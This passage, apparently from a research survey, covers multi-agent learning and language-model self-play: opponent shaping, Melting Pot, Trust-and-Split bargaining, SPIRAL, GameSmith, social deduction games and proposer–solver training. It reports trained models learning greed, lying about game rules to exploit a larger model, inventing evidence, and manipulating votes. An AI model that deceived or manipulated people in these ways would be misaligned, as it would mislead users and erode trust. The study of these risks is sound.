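The LOLA agent took the larger share when it played an ordinary learner, so it can exploit others to some extent. But the ordinary learner also did better than it would have against another ordinary learner. An agent that modelled its opponent as a LOLA learner gained no advantage over LOLA, and both players ended up slightly worse off than two LOLA agents, so at least in this game there was no arms race towards ever deeper models of the opponent.

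In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent each earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but lose 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. If both take every coin they can, they average zero points. Ordinary learners picked up coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. These LOLA agents could read the co-player's parameters, which a real rival would keep private. When they had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

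LOLA also assumes that the co-player is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each has a wrong model of the other. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other doing the same. This may explain why LOLA can move agents away from stable outcomes that ordinary learning would preserve.

### Melting Pot: cooperation among strangers

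LOLA agents mostly learned to cooperate with each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests whether agents also do well with co-players they have never met. It uses the idea behind autocurricula to produce tests instead of training tasks, since putting unfamiliar co-players into an existing game creates a new test with fairly little effort.

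The first version has 21 games and about 85 tests. Agents may train on a game for any length of time, but never with the co-players used in its tests. In some tests they form the majority and must deal with a few unfamiliar players. In others they are newcomers and must work out the other players' customs. A third kind of test fills every position with copies of a single agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved like it. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars, whose vehicles might be a small minority on the road one year and most of the traffic a few years later.

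The researchers trained three kinds of learning algorithm, each in a selfish version that learned from its own rewards and a "prosocial" version that learned from the group's average reward. In the Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial versions did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but much worse in the tests. They had met only cooperators during training, so they had not learned to protect themselves from defectors. Prosocial agents also did worse than selfish ones over the whole set of games.

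Cleanup was an important exception because only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Agents that sought only their own reward did poorly even when trained directly on the test co-players, because somebody had to do the cleaning. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will need to balance selfishness and concern for others depending on whom they are dealing with.

The tests with identical copies exposed another kind of overfitting. In a game about chemical reactions, some agents had specialised in one part of the work and relied on others to do the rest. This division of labour made the original group efficient but its members less adaptable, and a group made up entirely of copies of one specialist did badly.

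### Language models before and after training

Unlike these agents, language models have already learned from human text what promises, fairness and revenge are. The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested how much this knowledge helps them deal with strangers. It followed Melting Pot's method, but the games took place in written conversation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents built around the same small model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The teams wrote code that gave the model memory, calculations and instructions, but they did not train it.

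In one game, workers had to decide whether to strike for better pay or keep earning while others went on strike. In another, two villages negotiated a defence against raiders. The agents averaged 0.426 in unfamiliar scenarios, where 0 was the worst possible result and 1 the best. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline agent. Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to them. The contest used one small model that is now old, so its scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

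Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedy. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play on three social dilemmas, rewarding each player only for its own result. Every model they tested ended up greedy in every game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the options renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it, all of them cooperated to some extent at first but stopped during training.

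The most revealing game is Trust-and-Split, in which two players repeatedly divide ten coins. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines who values each coin at 10 points and who values it at 1, and these roles vary between rounds. Each player sends the other one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

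Both players do best when they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. That produces 100 points a round, so each player averages 50 over time. If both always demand everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The models trained in the ordinary way also averaged 27.5. They told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

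Rewarding the models for the players' combined score fixed the problem only when both players were trained this way. Two such models averaged 49.9 points each, but when one played against a greedy model, it averaged 17.5 and the greedy model averaged 50.6. Melting Pot found the same weakness in its prosocial agents.

Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, because LOLA would need far too much computation for a language model. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment instead uses

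A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ,

where A² is the other player's advantage, γ discounts the past, β sets the strength of the new term, and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected, and the training then reinforces actions that help the other player. If the agent has been doing badly, the sum is negative and the training reinforces actions that hurt the other player.

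Suppose an action loses the agent 1 and gains its partner 1, and ignore discounting by setting β and γ to 1. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 3, the total is −1 + 3 = 2 and training encourages the generous action. If they add up to −3, the total is −1 − 3 = −4 and training discourages it.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way learned to reciprocate. In Trust-and-Split, it averaged 41.6 points with a copy of itself. Against a greedy model it averaged 26.2, only a little less than its opponent's 30.0. It also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to their 37.1.

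The researchers also trained new models to beat fixed opponents. One learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to think only briefly. The smaller model sometimes lied about the rules, for example by insisting that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins, and the larger model gave in. Another new model faced the Qwen model trained with Advantage Alignment, found nothing to exploit, and learned to cooperate.

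Without the change in the learning rule (β = 0), every run ended with the models playing greedily, even though they also practised against their own past versions. Even with the change, two of eight runs with Qwen ended that way, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text. The training also requires information about how well the other player is doing, which companies with competing agents might not want to reveal.

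### Cooperation through a varied population

A newer result suggests that a special learning rule may be unnecessary if the co-players are varied enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks with memory on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Agents were not told which kind of opponent they were facing. Although each agent was trying to maximise only its own reward, the agents learned to cooperate with each other under two reinforcement learning algorithms.

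Weis and colleagues explain this by building up the result in stages:

1. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during the game and adapt to it. Its parameters stayed the same, so it did this through memory, as AdA did in XLand.
2. The researchers then froze this agent and trained another against it. The new agent learned extortion. It used the first agent's readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
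3. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, further training strengthened the change, and the pair ended up cooperating.

Cooperation required both a variety of co-players and uncertainty about who they were. Agents that trained only with another learning agent ended up defecting against each other. So did agents that knew from the start whom they were playing, since they had no need to learn how to adapt during the game.

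This is good evidence that exploitative skill can lead to cooperation when both sides have it and both can adapt. It also resembles AlphaStar's league, where a varied population produced something that self-play alone did not. However, the result comes from a game with two actions. Weis and colleagues expect it to carry over to large pretrained models, which also adapt to what they have just seen, but did not train any. Piche and colleagues' language models stayed greedy even after practicing against past versions of themselves. That fits the explanation, since past versions of one greedy model vary much less than randomly chosen strategies.

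### What competitive training might select for

Foerster and colleagues expected learning agents to take an active part in human society and warned that the outcomes would be disastrous if training failed to produce reciprocity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists work on autocurricula among the evolution-inspired approaches that some researchers consider a promising route to general AI. It also warns that selection in competitive multi-agent training could favour undesirable dispositions (tendencies to behave in certain ways) as well as undesirable capabilities, and the two may not be fully independent.

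It also distinguishes selection from competition. Trading programs that never change can compete without becoming more ruthless. The risk arises when agents adapt and the successful ones shape what comes next, as they must in an autocurriculum.

The experiments with language models support this concern. Models that were somewhat willing to cooperate at first became greedy because greed earned more. The one trained against GPT-OSS-120B also learned to lie. Deception earns more against a gullible opponent that never learns, and the co-player appears to have mattered here, since models trained against themselves reported their hands honestly.

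But less competitive training is not enough by itself. Agents rewarded for the group's success were easy targets in both Melting Pot and Trust-and-Split, and a population of easy targets gives others a reason to become exploiters. To resist exploitation, an agent needs some of the same abilities as an exploiter, such as recognising a lie and punishing defection. Leibo and colleagues write in their Melting Pot paper that its problems seem to require an understanding of deception as well as of trust, generosity and forgiveness. A developer who tried to remove every capability with a harmful use would probably remove reciprocity too.

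The choice of game is easier to control. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* pointed out that two-player zero-sum games offer no joint gains, so training on them cannot reward cooperation, no matter how varied the opponents are. Mixed-motive games can reward cooperation but don't guarantee it, as the greedy language models show.

Developers can measure how an agent affects others as well as how much it earns. In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues recorded the rewards of unfamiliar co-players and found that these were higher, on average, when the agents being tested were prosocial. An agent's own score would not have shown this benefit, nor would it show the harm done by an agent that succeeds at its partners' expense.

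## Language models playing games against themselves

In Trust-and-Split, researchers trained language models on a bargaining game to see how the models would bargain. Other researchers use games mainly as a way to make language models better at mathematics, science and logic. Their work tests the claim of generality directly, because they judge the models mainly on tasks outside the game.

### One model in both seats

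The model reads the rules, the current position and an instruction assigning it one of the players. It writes some reasoning and then a move. The game program applies the move and sends the new position back to the same model with the other player's instructions. At the end, the program awards +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, or 0 to both for a draw. Nobody has to write problems or mark answers, and the opponent improves whenever the model does.

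*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three such games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn Poker is a tiny version of poker in which each player holds a single card. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources that they value differently, and the player whose holdings gain more value wins.

The final result alone is a noisy reward, because the seats are unequal. The first player in Tic-Tac-Toe has an advantage, so a win from that seat says little about how well the model played. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of past results for each game G and seat p, called a baseline, and subtracts it from the result R:

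A = R − b.

After each game, the average moves 5% of the way towards the new result. Training then changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

Σ A ∇ log π(y | s, p, G),

where the sum runs over all the replies y that both players gave in positions s, and π is the probability that the model gives to a reply. The term ∇ log π is the change in θ that makes the reply more likely. If a player did better than its seat usually does, A is positive and training makes all its replies in that game more likely. If it did worse, training makes them less likely.

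Suppose the average reward is 0.5 for the first player and −0.5 for the second. If the first player wins, as expected, A is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the first player and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for the second. If the second player wins, A is 1.5 for the second player and −1.5 for the first, so the surprising result has three times as much influence on training. A draw gives −0.5 to the first player and 0.5 to the second, although both received a reward of 0. Subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the average direction of training, because the number subtracted does not depend on the reply.

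When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%.

### What three small games taught

The team tested five models on eight sets of questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning performances by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, in the same games.

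| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

None of the three games contains a mathematics problem, so the gains show transfer well beyond the games. But they are 8 to 10.5 points for the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and only 1.4 to 2 points for the other two. The base models may therefore have learned some things from the games that they could also have learned from ordinary further training, such as reasoning at length before answering.

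To find out what had transferred, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for three habits of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but, unsurprisingly, only 28% of solutions, since few mathematics problems call for it. These habits became more common as test scores rose, which fits the idea that the games taught them, but the analysis cannot show that the habits caused the higher scores.

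### Adding a cooperative game

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the negotiation game with a small version of Hanabi, in which both players earn a point whenever either one plays a card successfully. Training started from Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason at length. Because points arrive during the game, each reply gets credit only for the points that follow it. If the players score on turns 2 and 5, a reply on turn 1 gets credit for two points, one on turn 3 for one point, and one on turn 6 for none. As in SPIRAL, training then subtracts an average for the player's seat from this credit.

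Yuan and colleagues tested the trained model in two existing systems where several language models work on a question together. In MAD, the models debate in front of a judge, and in AutoGen, they collaborate. The average score over seven tests rose from 72.5 to 76.0 in MAD and from 79.1 to 82.2 in AutoGen. Working alone, the model improved from 60.7 to 62.8. In debates on hard science questions, the trained models were less likely to wander off the task or ignore what another model had written.

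The researchers conclude that competitive games prepare models for debate and cooperative games prepare them for collaboration. The claim about competitive games has some support, since models trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe or only on Kuhn Poker did better in the debates than a model trained only on Hanabi. In AutoGen, however, the poker and Hanabi models tied at 81.5. The largest gain in either system, 10 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, is three more correct answers out of 30. A general improvement in following long exchanges would explain the results about as well.

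The study also measures skill at Hanabi by pairing the model with itself. The earlier Hanabi experiments showed that such a test cannot measure whether the model learned to cooperate with strangers.

### Why winning tricks stay in the game

A reward for winning is the same however the model wins. In Kuhn Poker, a model can win by remembering to fold the lowest card when the opponent bets, or by listing the possible cases and comparing their expected values. Only the second method is useful in an exam. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds that a game's rules and setting never change. A mathematics problem keeps changing as each intermediate result opens up new sub-problems, so a model that has practised only on games may not learn to adapt its reasoning as it goes.

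Their remedy is to have GPT-4 read a sample of the games and grade the reasoning. One grade, φ, runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for fully general reasoning. Another, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. The training signal A becomes

Aφ + 0.2ψ.

Suppose a win is worth A = 0.8. With the best grades, it counts as 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. With the worst grades, it counts as −0.2, so training discourages the model from winning that way. For a loss with A = −0.8, the game with the best reasoning counts as −0.6 and the one with the worst as −0.2, so training penalises good reasoning more than bad. Over equal numbers of such wins and losses, the φ term cancels out and only the ψ term favours the better reasoner. Grading for generality therefore helps only to the extent that a model that reasons more generally also wins more often.

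Feng and colleagues report that Stratagem raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME from 10% to 20%, or from three correct answers to six, and its score on a programming test by about 10 points. On AMC, another mathematics competition, the score rose from 50% to 60%, while their own rerun of SPIRAL scored 45%, less than the untrained model. Liu and colleagues had reported that SPIRAL raised the AMC score from 42.4% to 61.6%, averaged over 32 attempts at each question. Results on such short tests clearly depend heavily on the set-up, so Stratagem's diagnosis is more convincing than the size of its gains.

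### GameSmith: generating and checking new games

If variety produces general skills, three games are too few, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to invent more. GPT-5 works from three templates based on the SPIRAL games, for placing marks on a grid, betting on hidden cards and trading resources. The templates' fixed code handles tasks such as dealing cards, hiding private information and assigning rewards. GPT-5 describes a new game in words, then, in a second role, writes only the functions specific to that game, such as the one that decides who has won. In one new grid game, a player who completes a square of their own marks loses. In one new card game, the hand with the higher median card wins.

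GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 of them entered the collection. With the three original games, they make 29 families, which contain 336 variants. Some variants change the rules or board size, and others change only the symbols and wording.

A program can run without errors and still implement the wrong rules. Most of the team's checks therefore play two copies of a game from the same random seed, with the same moves, and compare what happens:

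- Changing only the symbols must leave the result the same, while changing a rule must affect play.
- Replacing the opponent's hidden cards must not change anything the player sees before the cards are revealed.
- Qwen3-32B writes a second version of the game from the description alone, and both versions must give the same result for all 60 seeds.
- A game that always gives the same results as an existing one counts as a duplicate.

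Other checks confirm that every game ends, that the rewards sum to zero and that simple bots playing for their own advantage reach a decisive result in at least a quarter of games. The researchers added the bot test after finding a trading game in which no sensible player would accept a trade.

Li and colleagues then tested the checks by planting 30 errors in the three original games, and the checks caught them all. Only the second implementation exposed the errors that named the loser as the winner, because such a game still ends properly and its rewards still add up to zero. They also read ten of the new games by hand. Eight matched their descriptions exactly, and two had small deviations, such as a rounding rule that changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases. The paper does not fully explain how the final 26 games were selected. Seventy-five passed the replay tests, but it lists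 only a handful of later rejections.

### Training on 29 families

Training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself and the smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model plays against itself and learns from the results.

With hundreds of variants, the model plays each one too rarely for SPIRAL's running averages to be reliable. GameSmith's method, CRAB, calculates the baseline as

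b = (Kȳ + κm)/(K + κ).

Here ȳ is the average result of the K other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch, m is a prediction based on the game's rules, its size and the seat, and κ sets how much the prediction counts. In the main experiments, the model plays each variant five times, so K is 4. κ is also 4, which gives the average and the prediction equal weight. If the other four plays averaged 0.6 and the prediction is 0.2, the baseline is 0.4 and a win counts as 0.6. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how favourable the position was before each move.

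The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. All the distilled models learned from the same teacher. The three versions that include the teacher's reasoning used the same amount of text.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
| Teacher's moves without its reasoning | 28.8 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
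| Teacher's solutions to non-game problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
| Teacher's play in the three SPIRAL games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 42.7 | 62.7 |
| Teacher's play in the GameSmith games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| GameSmith games, then the model's own self-play | 64.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 65.4 |

The non-game problems are the most important control. They came from eight existing datasets, and the team kept only the teacher's correct solutions. Although about 43% of these problems were competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher on the mathematics tests after learning from the games (45.7) than from the problems (40.6). Li and colleagues suggest that the new card and trading games help because players have to do arithmetic to work out their scores.

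Mistral-Nemo is the exception. Training on non-game problems raised its score by 10.6 points, while training on the GameSmith games raised it by only 4.8 and training on the three SPIRAL games lowered it slightly. Even after self-play, it was 4.9 points behind the version trained on non-game problems. Li and colleagues call it the weakest of the four models, but their experiments do not explain why it gained so little from games.

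### What produced the gains

The larger teacher accounts for most of the improvement. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the full GameSmith training added 19.4 points, but training on the teacher's solutions to non-game problems alone added 15.3. Replacing those problems with GameSmith games added another 1.7 points, and the model's own self-play added the remaining 2.4.

The useful part of the teacher's play was its written reasoning. When Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept only the moves, all four models did much worse than before training. They had learned to answer immediately, and three of them often gave answers in the format of a game move. Practice in long reasoning is therefore essential. This also fits the collapse in SPIRAL when the model stopped writing its reasoning.

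The variety of games has a smaller but clear effect. With the number of recorded games held fixed, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1 with 4 game families to 63.5 with 23, with the largest gain between 4 and 8. Recording more games from all 29 families stopped helping after about 1,000. In SPIRAL, by contrast, the same model scored 43.4 after training on Kuhn Poker alone and only 44.5 when the other two games were added.

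Variety also keeps self-play from running out of challenges. During self-play on the three SPIRAL games, the share of draws rose from 7–13% at the start to 25–31% at the end. Two good players always draw at Tic-Tac-Toe, so neither has much left to learn from the other. On GameSmith's games, draws stayed at about 15% or less. The new challenges came largely from the games GPT-5 supplied, as they came from the task generator in XLand.

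The best evidence that the opponent matters comes from SPIRAL, where the models had no teacher. Besides using self-play, Liu and colleagues trained models against opponents that never changed. Training against random moves failed. Training against a fixed Gemini model raised the win rate from 0% to 62.5% but improved test scores less than self-play did. The researchers infer that the model had learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses. The self-play model won about half its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, which they take as a sign of a constant challenge. A win rate near 50% is weak evidence of progress compared with the test scores, because two copies that had stopped learning would also split their games.

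Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained on Tic-Tac-Toe against a fixed expert became better at that game than one trained through self-play, but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. A model trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert scored zero in every other game. Self-play, in which the opponent changes during training, can therefore keep a model from learning only how to beat one player.

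In GameSmith, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points after distillation. With SPIRAL's baseline instead of CRAB, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 1.7, so the benefit depends on the learning method as well as the opponent. The comparison slightly favours self-play, because the team reported a selected checkpoint from each self-play run but always the last one from distillation. The team did not give the distilled models the same amount of reinforcement learning on non-game problems, so the gain might come from extra reinforcement learning of any kind.

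Self-play also used much more compute than distillation. The 12 self-play runs took about 9,100 GPU hours, or roughly 760 per run, while the 16 distillation runs took about 360, or roughly 23 per run. However, distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, so it isn't an option for the strongest model. These experiments used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the one in SPIRAL that had already learned to reason well gained only 1.4 points. They provide little evidence of how much self-play in such games could improve the most capable models.

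### Bargaining for relative advantage

Simple Negotiation and the trading games in GameSmith are zero-sum, although trade normally benefits both sides. Suppose a trade is worth 10 to one player and 12 to the other. Both would gain, but the first player would fall behind by 2 and should refuse if nothing else is on offer. Training on such a game teaches a model to compare its gain with its partner's, and never rewards it for the size of their combined gain.

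Self-play did improve this kind of bargaining. Training on the three SPIRAL games raised the model's win rate against a fixed opponent from 33% to 51% on trading games that Li and colleagues had kept out of training. Players in these games choose their offers from a menu, so the improvement does not involve persuasion. It also does not show that a model would find good agreements where joint gains count, which the greedy models in Trust-and-Split failed to do.

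Liu and colleagues also tested their models on an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception. Against Gemini, the base model won 50% of its games and the model trained on all three games won 84%. A model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe, where nobody can lie, won 80%, and one trained only on negotiation won 83%. Most of the improvement probably came from getting better at text games in general, not from practicing deception.

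### Word games that reward manipulation

Other games reward manipulation directly. In 2024, the SPAG project trained language models by self-play on Adversarial Taboo, a game in which an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word and the defender tries to guess it. If the word is "umbrella", the attacker might ask what people carry when it rains. The defender loses by answering "an umbrella" but wins by identifying "umbrella" as the secret word. Li and colleagues cite SPAG among the projects whose gains carried over to general reasoning, but the attacker's task is to exploit another speaker's willingness to answer.

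Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models on this game and on a cooperative one. In the cooperative game, a speaker describes an object one feature at a time, and both players earn more if the listener identifies it quickly. A good speaker has to anticipate how the listener will interpret each word, just as the attacker has to anticipate the defender's suspicions. The researchers added a version of the idea behind LOLA that needs less computation, so that each player's training takes account of how the other will learn from its move. They report that the models handled unfamiliar strategic tasks better than models trained with standard methods. Predicting a listener's response can help a speaker inform or manipulate, and the rewards in each game determined which of these the models practised.

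### Persuasion in games of hidden roles

In social deduction games, players must work out who is lying. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a text version of Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a set of rooms while one impostor secretly kills them. When someone finds a body, the survivors talk and then vote to eject a suspect.

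The final result of a game gives little information about which messages helped, so Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates to predict the impostor after each message, which they call listening. For speaking, they added up the probabilities that the living crewmates gave to the true impostor and rewarded each message by the change in this sum. If three crewmates give the impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 after it, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.6. During training, impostors received the opposite reward, for leading the crewmates away from the truth.

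Crewmates trained this way won twice as often as those trained only on the game's result. Most of the improvement came from learning to listen. Even without a reward for speaking, crewmates that had learned to listen shared their suspicions and benefited from the discussion. The researchers then let crewmates and impostors train against each other's earlier versions, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The impostors learned to imitate how crewmates talked and to accuse someone else, and crewmates that had not seen the murder sometimes believed them.

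The crewmates also lied, often inventing evidence against the impostor, because they were rewarded for messages that moved the others towards the right answer, whether or not the messages were true. They were deceiving their teammates while cooperating with them. Sarkar and colleagues consider this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and call for future training to reward truthfulness.

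When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. This won almost every game, but only while all the crewmates followed the convention and the impostor did not know about it. The researchers prevented this by freezing one crewmate's policy, so the others had to work with a partner that did not share their convention.

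*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study covering six games. In each game, the researchers trained one player while the others stayed fixed. Rewarding only the final result worked unreliably. In Werewolf, where villagers try to identify hidden wolves, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. An exception was a model that always played the Assassin in Avalon, a role that can win at the end by identifying a player called Merlin. This model improved steadily by saying very little until the final guess.

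More specific rewards worked better, including for deception. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models to play someone who knew who the werewolf was and had to turn the vote against an innocent player. All five models improved, by 2.1% to 28.7%, and in the most successful case the werewolf's side won 48% more often. In another experiment, the model wrote a single message before a group voted on a proposed team, and its reward depended on whether the vote went its way. All five models became more persuasive, by 10.6% to 21.3%. The listeners were fixed language models, so these figures may overstate how well the messages would work on people or on opponents that learn to resist.

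## Language models that write their own problems

GameSmith relied on GPT-5 to invent games for a smaller model to play. In asymmetric self-play, the learning system invents its own tasks. A proposer writes problems and a solver tries to solve them. The proposer earns a reward for problems that are hard for the solver but not impossible, so it has to find harder ones as the solver improves.

### From Alice and Bob to R-Zero

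Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced the method in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), using two versions of one agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts in a simulated world, and Bob then has to undo or repeat what she did. Alice's reward increases with how much longer Bob takes than she did, which favors tasks that are quick for her and slow for him. Bob rarely faces an impossible task, because Alice has just carried out the actions herself.

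A language model, by contrast, can write a problem that has no solution. Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this with a Python interpreter. The model writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to find the output. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Although it practised only on its own programming tasks, its scores on mathematics tests also rose.

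Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer's usual reward is 1 − s, or zero if every attempt fails. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the reward is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The reward is zero if all eight attempts succeed, because the problem is too easy, and also if all eight fail, because the problem may be impossible. It is highest, at 0.875, when exactly one of the eight succeeds.

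R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues also published in 2025, uses no interpreter. It starts with two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them alternately. The proposer writes a mathematics question and the solver answers it several times. The proposer earns the smaller of s and 1 − s, where s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If five of ten answers agree, it earns 0.5, and if nine agree, it earns 0.1. The solver then trains on the most common answer as if it were correct.

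If the solver makes the same mistake in six of ten attempts, this training reinforces the mistake. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025) reports that the share of R-Zero's training answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

### One model in two roles

An autocurriculum requires only that progress in one role changes the task in the other, so the roles can share one network. Absolute Zero uses one set of parameters and switches roles by changing the prompt, and self-play in Go also uses one network for both players.

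Liu and colleagues tested this with SPICE, a later system that also uses one model for both roles. They saved copies of the model during training and paired later copies with an early one. The early solver's success rate fell from 55% on the early proposer's problems to 35% on problems from later proposers. The success rate on the early proposer's problems rose from 55% with the early solver to 85% with later ones. Each role was therefore making the other's task harder.

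Unlike the two players in Go, the proposer and solver have partly shared interests, because the proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver never solves. But the proposer still benefits when the solver usually fails, so it can gain by learning this particular solver's weaknesses, which is a narrow kind of exploitative skill. Neither role requires cooperating with an unfamiliar partner, and the experiments did not test whether the models could do so.

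Using one model also means the proposer and solver have the same knowledge. Liu and colleagues argue that this "information symmetry" prevents the proposer from really challenging the solver and leads to simpler, more repetitive problems. Go programs that train against copies of themselves have a similar weakness, since each copy has the same blind spots.

### The base model's ceiling

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examines whether Absolute Zero teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it can already solve. It compares trained models with their 3- and 7-billion-parameter base models on programming and mathematics tests, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

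Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, the model does far better with one attempt, but the base model could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

The self-play models did better than the base models when both had few attempts. With many attempts, the base models did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play made the models more reliable without visibly extending the range of problems they could solve.

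Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play cannot discover a solution to which the base model gives zero probability, because reinforcement learning only strengthens what the model sometimes produces. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the limit depends on the number of attempts made in training. A good proposer might raise that limit by supplying easier problems that lead towards a hard one. The experiments covered one system and two small models, so they do not rule this out.

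### Proposers that repeat themselves

A proposer can lead the solver towards harder problems only if it keeps finding useful new ones, and R-Zero's proposer soon stops finding them. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with R-Zero for five rounds. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

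R-Zero penalises repetition by grouping similarly worded questions in a batch and lowering the reward for questions in large groups. But it ignores earlier batches, so the proposer can return to old questions, much as a rock-paper-scissors learner can cycle back to rock. It also compares only wording, so it may not penalise questions that require the same calculation, such as one about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and their wheels. During training, the penalty fell even as the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%.

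R-Diverse keeps a record of all earlier questions. It also has another model turn each question into a short program, then compares the programs instead of the wording. With these changes, the average score kept rising and reached 52.6 after five rounds, although GPT-4o still classified 53% of the final questions as repeats.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that most of the narrowing in R-Zero's proposer happens between the first and second rounds. To counter this, they block a random part of its vocabulary and change the blocked words with every batch, so that the proposer cannot rely on a fixed template. With 25% of the vocabulary blocked, an 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 on six mathematics tests, compared with 39.4 for ordinary R-Zero and 38.9 before training. Blocking 25% lowered a 4-billion-parameter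 model's score by almost two points, while blocking 15% raised it by one.

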